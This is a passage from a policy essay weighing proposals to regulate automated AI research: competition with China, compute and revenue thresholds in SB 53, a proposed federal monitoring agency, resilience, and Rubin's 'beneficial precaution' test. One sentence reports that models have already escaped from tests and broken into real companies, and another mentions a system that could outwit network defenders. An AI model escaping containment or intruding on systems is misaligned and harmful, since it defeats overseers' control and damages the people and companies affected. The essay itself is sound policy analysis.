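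Critics of regulation most often raise competition with China. The American Spectator's *Newsom Goes Easy on AI — for Now* argues that AI will take off anyway, and that it is better for American companies to lead than less accountable Chinese ones. This objection is stronger the longer a rule delays American companies. A 60- to 90-day wait, which Lifland expects to set them back about two months, would use up only part of the American lead, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months at most. A pause of several years by the United States alone would far exceed that lead. Sanders and Casar want international agreements for this reason, but their pause would begin before anyone had signed one.

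Rules made early may also target the wrong thing. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems" (quoted in California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). SB 53 has a version of this problem. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then after three years a company can build an equally capable model with a twenty-seventh of the compute. The startups whose whole purpose is to automate AI research also have hardly any revenue. Becker's bill avoids this problem by letting officials set the numbers and change them every quarter, but this gives them a good deal of discretion.

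Delaying new models does harm even when nothing goes wrong in the rule-making. If every later model arrives two months late, so do the discoveries made with it, including treatments for people who will die in those two months. Supporters of regulation tend to ignore this. The harm varies between rules, though. A limit on automated research leaves today's models on sale, and most businesses have barely begun to use them.

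The objection about state power is harder to answer. The agency that Sanders and Casar propose would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Its officials would know more about the most capable AI than anybody outside the companies, and could threaten a shutdown to get other things they wanted. The bill would ban, among other capabilities, "undermining the U.S. government", a phrase that a future administration could read broadly. Court review, published reasons and expiry dates would help prevent abuse, but they would also slow down an agency whose main justification is that it can act fast. However, leaving the feedback loop unregulated may also concentrate power, in whichever company gets furthest ahead.

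In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call for institutional reform and regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change.

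Unlike every rule above, resilience works no matter who builds the dangerous system. Better-defended computer networks are as useful against a Chinese model or a stolen one as against a model from California. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace of change, a few months' delay at the frontier would also harm society less than critics fear, because organisations could not have absorbed the new models at once anyway. However, resilience is slow to build because hospitals and power companies take years to replace their systems, and an acceleration that took months would arrive before they had finished. Resilience would also not help much against a system that could outwit the people defending the networks.

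### Acting before the experts agree

Legislators cannot settle the dispute over whether the feedback loop will lead to runaway improvement. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve the disagreement among specialists, so waiting for them to agree may not help either.

In *Beneficial Precaution*, the legal scholar Rubin proposes that governments energetically adopt measures that would soften a catastrophe if it came, and that would bring immediate benefits, or only minor costs, if it did not. Rubin takes the idea from climate change, on which, he says, specialists disagreed for about three decades. Renewable energy, mass transit and better buildings would have been worth having even if the sceptics had been right.

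A measure that helps whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming can appeal to people with different forecasts. Suppose a pause would do 70 units of good if an explosion is coming and 30 units of harm if it is not. The pause is a good idea only if the probability of an explosion is above 30%. Ege Erdil, who gave about 20% for an explosion before 2029, would reject it, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave more than 50%, would support it. Both would support a measure that does 20 units of good if an explosion is coming and 2 if it is not.

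Rubin fears mass unemployment that destroys democracy, so he suggests job retraining, more money for the arts and an education that prepares people for leisure. These measures would not slow the loop or make it safer, but his test is useful for sorting the rules in this section. Faster incident reports and independent checks on laboratory security pass it easily, because models have already escaped from tests and broken into real companies. Verified figures on compute probably pass too. A short waiting period comes close to what Rubin describes, since it would be a small burden unless progress becomes very fast.

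Rubin's approach is to identify measures that are worth taking under either forecast. A cap on research compute is harder to classify, since it has drawbacks from the first day. A moratorium on data centres or a ban on superintelligence clearly fails the test, and anyone who supports one has to believe that the danger is likely enough, or bad enough, to justify the drawbacks. That belief may be correct. If the more alarming forecast is right, the measures that pass Rubin's test may not be enough, just as solar panels and trains were a good idea in 1990 but would not have been a complete climate policy.
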